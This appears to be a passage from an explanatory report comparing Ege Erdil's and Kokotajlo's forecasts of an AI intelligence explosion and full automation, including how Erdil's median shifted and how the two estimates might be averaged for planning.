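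Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a longer timeline than Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and has a median of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if out-of-date knowledge simply made people predict slow progress.

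The two men disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself very rapidly with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence. Access to the latest results has not settled this dispute about what drives progress. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a similar, earlier disagreement between Erdil and Barnett, which working together as researchers at Epoch AI had not settled. Erdil expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more, and Barnett expected it in 10 to 15.

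Erdil's forecast has also changed. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, when Erdil was leaving Epoch AI to launch a company called Mechanize, the headline figure for AGI was another three decades, or about 2055. The new median, 2040, is fifteen years earlier, though AGI and full automation may not mean quite the same thing. An office that saw only the 2040 date might mistake a recent revision by someone inside a leading company for an old opinion.

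If Kokotajlo's figure is taken as 50%, the plain average with Erdil's 20% is 35%. Giving Erdil three times Kokotajlo's weight for current hands-on work lowers it to 27.5%. Both agree that their probabilities don't differ hugely and that either one calls for a serious plan. Their forecasts for 2027 are much further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The office can score these 2027 forecasts in about a year.
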